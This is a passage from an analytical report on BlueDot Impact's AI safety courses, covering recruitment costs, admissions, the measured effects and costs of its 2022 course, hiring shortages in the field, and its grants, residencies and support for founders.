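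Finding people outside the usual networks also costs money. In June 2024, BlueDot spent £228 on LinkedIn advertising for each applicant it accepted, and £345 on Twitter. Reddit advertising cost £1,575 per application, and BlueDot accepted none of those applicants. At early 2025 rates, a facilitator for a group of eight cost about £148 per participant, less than BlueDot had spent to find each one through LinkedIn. Recommendations cost almost nothing and brought in about 60% of accepted participants in March, which gives a small organisation a strong reason to keep recruiting from the same circles.

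In *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (Into AI Safety, 2025), the host, who had worked for BlueDot as a facilitator, asked its product manager about exclusion, elitism and echo chambers in AI safety. BlueDot's most practical responses to these concerns are that its readings are free to everyone, that The Future of AI requires no application, and that local groups can teach the same material to people BlueDot turns away.

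### Admissions in 2026

BlueDot now puts more weight on what applicants are already doing. BlueDot Impact's *Am I the right fit for BlueDot's courses*, written when it had trained about 2,000 people, asked readers whether they were willing to take a leap, such as changing careers. Its more recent *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* looks for people who are already applying for jobs, going to events, building things or talking to people in the field. It says BlueDot rejects more than half of applicants, including some with impressive CVs who wrote three-word answers. Actions are harder to fake than plans, which matters now that anyone can ask a language model for a specific, well-written plan. But going to events and meeting people in the field is much easier in San Francisco or London than in most other places.

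The number of applications has grown greatly. Jack & Jill, a recruiter, puts it at more than 100 a day. The *Opportunities Board* summary of BlueDot's own advertisement doesn't include the number of applications, but it does include a target of over 1,000 participants a month. If BlueDot rejects more than half of applicants, it would need over 2,000 applications a month to reach that target, or about 100 every working day, so the recruiter's figure is plausible. In March 2024, reviewing a little over a thousand applications took several days, and Jones found it mentally exhausting. BlueDot would now have to review that many every two weeks, and a reviewer with only a few minutes for each person will probably rely heavily on the AI score.

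BlueDot may be spreading this work among more people. Its advertisement for a technical course lead, also on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, listed admissions as a duty, and the one for AGI Strategy listed choosing participants. These staff should be better judges of their own subject than a general administrator, but they also have to rewrite the curriculum and advise promising participants.

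Applicants rejected by mistake lose more than they used to. BlueDot tells applicants that they can read the AGI Strategy material without a place on the course, and that they are really applying to join a community of more than 8,000 people. It also gives members career advice, small grants for projects, and larger grants to help them change careers.

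## Whether the courses bring more people into AI safety work

BlueDot seems to have published only one detailed study of what its participants did next. It covers the alignment course that BlueDot's founders ran in early 2022, while they still worked for EA Cambridge. They received 450 applications, offered 342 places and spent £440 per student. By their estimate, 18 of the 342 people were working on AI safety when they were offered places, and 123 were about two years later.

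### The 2022 course

BlueDot worked out the first number from application forms, where people had given a CV or LinkedIn profile, their experience in AI safety and their career plans. For the second, staff searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. They counted people who did such work roughly full-time. BlueDot gave the result as 37%, although 123 of 342 is 36%. That error is harmless, but the change of method may have affected the comparison. Staff looked harder for AI safety work the second time, so they were more likely to find it, and they were judging their own course.

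BlueDot divided the 105 extra people by what they had written when they applied. Of these, 85 had wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. BlueDot credited the course with helping them find good roles sooner and do better work in them. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, because they either intended to do something else or had no plans. BlueDot compared their plans from January 2022 with what they later did, read their survey answers, and concluded that most would not be in AI safety without the course.

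If the course cost £440 for each of the 342 people, the total was about £150,000. That is roughly £1,400 for each of the 105, or £7,500 for each of the 20. The £440 probably includes staff time, since paying facilitators £800 a group costs only about £130 per person in groups of six.

The £7,500 figure is rough, but it better reflects the course's counterfactual effect, because BlueDot can't take full credit for the 85 people who were already heading into AI safety work. BlueDot wrote that "most of the 20" owed their change of career to the course, then counted all 20 in its conclusion. If the true number was 11, each cost about £13,700. ChatGPT also came out during those two years and drew a lot of attention to AI, so some of the 20 might have changed direction anyway. But some of the 85 might have given up without the course. If that is true of one in ten, the course added about 28 people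 at roughly £5,400 each.

BlueDot could estimate how many people its course brings into AI safety work by comparing the applicants it only just accepted with those it only just rejected. Jamie Bernardi, a BlueDot co-founder who helped to run the course, has argued that it is impossible to know what participants would have done without it, because people take a course when they are already interested in its subject. That is too pessimistic, since the two groups should be about equally keen and qualified. If 30% of the first group and 24% of the second later worked in the field, the course would have raised the share by about six percentage points. BlueDot claimed an effect of about this size for 2022 (20 out of 342, or 6%).

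BlueDot turned down only 108 people that year, and it would need roughly 1,000 on each side of the admission cutoff to reliably detect such a small difference. It now probably rejects more than 1,000 people a month, so it could find enough borderline cases within a year or so. Rejected applicants can read the curriculum on their own or apply again, which would make the course look less useful than it is. A lottery for the last few places on each run of the course would make the comparison fairer, because staff could not favour the better candidates.

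These costs exclude participants' time. At five hours a week for eight weeks, 342 people would have spent up to 13,700 hours on the course, or more than seven years of full-time work. Valued at £15 an hour, that time adds £205,000, more than the course itself cost, and raises the cost per redirected person to nearly £18,000. This is an upper estimate, because some of those hours were presumably useful or enjoyable to people who never entered the field.

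Even £18,000 is cheap for someone who then spends years on the problem, but the course is often only the first expense. MATS (2026), a ten-week research fellowship that many people later apply to, offers a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, or about $30,000 per fellow before housing, meals and travel.

BlueDot expected its later courses to achieve more than the 2022 one because it had improved them and graduates had more jobs to apply for. But more jobs also make it easier to enter the field without a course, which weakens the second reason. Most of the current group courses are also shorter than the 2022 course, so the 2022 results may not apply to them.

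### What the later figures count

BlueDot has since published several larger claims with much less detail.

| Year | People counted | Outcome | Result | Already there before the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 342 people offered places in 2022 | AI safety work, roughly full-time | 123 people (36%) | 18 |
| 2025 | About 5,000 people trained | "High-impact jobs" | Around 1,000 (20%) | Not given |
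| 2026 | Graduates, total not given | "Impactful roles" within six months | 25% | Not given |
| 2026 | Alumni, total not given | Working on making AI go well | "100s" | Not given |

The 1,000 people in BlueDot Impact's 2025 count worked at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. BlueDot did not report how many already had those jobs before they took a course. The count also covers biosecurity and policy, so it can't be compared directly with the 2022 study.

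BlueDot Impact's current home page claims that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. "Land" implies a new role, which would be a better measure than the one from 2025, but BlueDot doesn't explain how it got the figure. If all 10,000 people trained had graduated, 25% would be 2,500 people, about as many as the chief executive estimates work in the entire field. So BlueDot must be counting many roles other than full-time AI safety work, or far fewer than 10,000 people must have graduated, or both.

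BlueDot counted around 1,000 people in 2025 but only "100s" in 2026, even though it had trained thousands more by then. It may have applied a stricter test the second time, in which case the smaller number is more relevant here.

### Whether the field still needs introductions

In 2020 the field clearly needed introductory courses. Bernardi recalls that newcomers were usually told to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion, or to talk to researchers. Beginners who read the forum couldn't tell the important posts from the half-finished ideas. Talking to researchers used up the researchers' time and favoured people confident enough to ask. A course could put the best material in order and give everyone a common starting point. Some researchers objected that serious people could already teach themselves. Bernardi answered that even very able people lose time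 that way and may miss the best work. Bernardi also accepted that a short course can't teach machine learning and attracts only people who already have some interest.

Critics now argue that the shortage has shifted from newcomers to senior people. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical AI safety. Interviewees described plenty of talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. More money doesn't solve this quickly, because a senior researcher can mentor only a few people well. On this view, another introductory course produces more applicants for the same number of jobs.

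The number of people already in training supports the critics. Kairos and Constellation, which run programmes for people entering the field, expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, close to the size of the field. These fellowships are still very hard to get into. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), 2,203 people applied for its summer programme and 126 (5.7%) received offers. Pivotal, a similar fellowship, typically accepts around 3% of applicants.

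But a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that a shortage of places is the only constraint. Of the 804 applicants who reached the last stage at MATS, mentors ranked only 189 as people they might take. Two-thirds of those got offers, leaving 63 on the waiting list. Mentors may have stopped ranking once they had enough names, but if they had wanted many more of the applicants, the waiting list would probably have been longer.

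The shortage of jobs also affects the cost calculation. One more suitable applicant adds a whole worker if the post would otherwise stay empty, but can at most make the hire slightly better if the employer already has ten suitable applicants. Some of the 20 people redirected in 2022 may have taken jobs that others would have done nearly as well. If so, each extra worker cost more than £7,500.

The second complaint is that employers want people who need little training, and BlueDot's own research supports this. Its staff spoke to hiring managers in research, policy and communications for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers wanted people who could lead work independently, with a strong record and a serious concern about AI risk. Most of these employers couldn't match the salaries of large technology companies. BlueDot replies that the record can come from another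 field, and that capable outsiders mainly lack context, which its AGI Strategy course provides.

80,000 Hours' *Survey results* offers some independent support for this. It reports answers from 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, who named BlueDot's courses more often than any other programme as a way to prepare. Several thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, enough background to get a job outside technical research. The exclusion of technical research is important because most fellowships train researchers. The leaders' view also implies that the course is most useful to people who already have the skills, so BlueDot's choice of participants matters at least as much as its teaching.

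Anthropic (2026) is recruiting professors, founders and experienced engineers for placements of six weeks to six months, so even an employer willing to train senior technical people expects it to take longer than 25 hours. Recruits need no background in machine learning, and they get a mentor and pay equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year. This confirms that experienced outsiders can be worth retraining, but only a rich company can pay that much.

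### Managers, founders and local groups

Kairos and Constellation worry instead that the pipeline turns people into researchers whether or not research suits them. They count about seven fellowships for other kinds of work, with around 300 fellows in 2026. They describe a research career that starts with a BlueDot course and leads through several fellowships to a junior and then a senior post, but they see no similar path for programme managers, operations staff or founders. In their experience, a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy for other work may get hundreds of applications but no more than five that meet the basic requirements.

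Their evidence is largely anecdotal, and they were advertising a residency for such people at the time. They also concede that organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field fairly easily. Jobs such as running a fellowship are harder to fill because they require knowing the field well enough to judge which projects are worth doing. BlueDot's introductory course could help here, because it is open to people who don't intend to do research. After the course, though, researchers can apply to many fellowships, while good managers mostly have to rely on personal contacts.

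Others have begun to fill this gap. In autumn 2026, MATS introduced a track for founders and people who want to build the field. BlueDot's chief executive is one of the mentors. According to MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, a fellow might run workshops for policymakers or try to persuade a group such as maths olympiad winners to work on AI safety.

People who run local groups complain of an effect BlueDot didn't intend, which is that when they propose their own course, funders and experienced colleagues often ask why they don't just send people to BlueDot. The local organisers reply that their courses can take people BlueDot rejected or who missed its deadline, and can introduce them to others nearby. Running a course is also good training for the organisers, as BlueDot's own origins in Cambridge show. Sceptics of local courses answer that technical AI safety is much the same problem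 everywhere, so newcomers should take the best course they can find.

Both sides can be right, because a local group can use the central curriculum, as AI Safety Montréal does. Erwan has publicly agreed with much of the organisers' complaint and would welcome a rival that did BlueDot's job better. BlueDot also funds some local work, and in April 2026 it reported giving $4,800 to AI Safety Poland for meetups around the country. Hundreds of people had attended, and the group had referred dozens of people who then took a BlueDot course. The same amount would pay about four facilitators for the AGI Strategy course, enough for some 32 participants.

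### Grants, residencies and founders

BlueDot has responded to the shortage of jobs mainly by paying people itself. By November 2026 it had awarded $12.6 million in grants, enough to pay facilitators for about 80,000 places on its AGI Strategy course at current rates.

By April 2026, BlueDot had made 77 rapid grants totalling just over $50,000, an average of about $650. Most paid for computing to run experiments, and most recipients were course participants or facilitators working on technical research. BlueDot widened the scheme because it judged that some of its best grants had gone to other things, such as meetups, a reading group and an entrepreneur testing an idea for a company.

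BlueDot now also offers larger grants, of $20,000 to $200,000, to people leaving their jobs to enter the field, people starting projects, and people covering AI and biological risks in the media. If all $12.6 million had gone to grants of that size, it would have funded between 63 and 630 people or projects. A career grant lets someone start without waiting for a job opening, but it doesn't provide the kind of experienced supervisor that MATS's interviewees found scarce.

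BlueDot has tried to provide more of that attention in person. BlueDot Impact's *A BlueDot incubator v1* describes how seven people spent five days in BlueDot's office studying threats and developing projects. They wrote six proposals, on subjects from data centre security to simulated crises. BlueDot aimed to find at least one pair of co-founders, and a week later it wasn't sure whether it had.

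A larger trial followed in Berkeley from 31 August to 3 September 2026. BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* (2026) describes four days in which 24 participants, some of whom already worked in the field, read primary sources, argued positions they had not chosen, and wrote memos on their career options. Earlier in the year, BlueDot had recommended AGI Strategy as the way to acquire context. After the residential week, it published a post called "Can you teach context?", so it apparently still considered the question open.

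BlueDot also looks for people who can create jobs for others. In late 2025 it reported that 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for earlier ventures had joined its AGI Strategy course. It invited a handful of them to incubator weeks and had spent $130,000 of a $1 million fund, on insurance against AI risks and on the security of critical infrastructure. One successful founder could employ several course graduates. But new companies often fail, and founders need the same scarce senior staff as everyone else.

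BlueDot has changed its career advice to match, and now tells newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from open jobs. This encourages the independence that employers want, and is sensible for someone with savings, a grant or a record that will attract funders. It is harder to follow for a recent graduate who needs a salary and someone to learn from.

In all this, BlueDot concedes that cheap courses are not enough, as it had already acknowledged in its recruitment advertising. It no longer hopes that a good introduction will usually lead to useful work without much further help. But this doesn't show that the courses were a poor investment, since they are how BlueDot meets many of the people it later funds, and finding those people another way would also cost money.

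BlueDot doesn't appear to have published any study of whether the grants and residencies do better, and these programmes will make its placement figures harder to interpret. Someone who leaves a job to take a BlueDot grant could count as having landed an impactful role, even if no other organisation has employed or funded them yet. A useful follow-up to the 2022 study would count those people separately.
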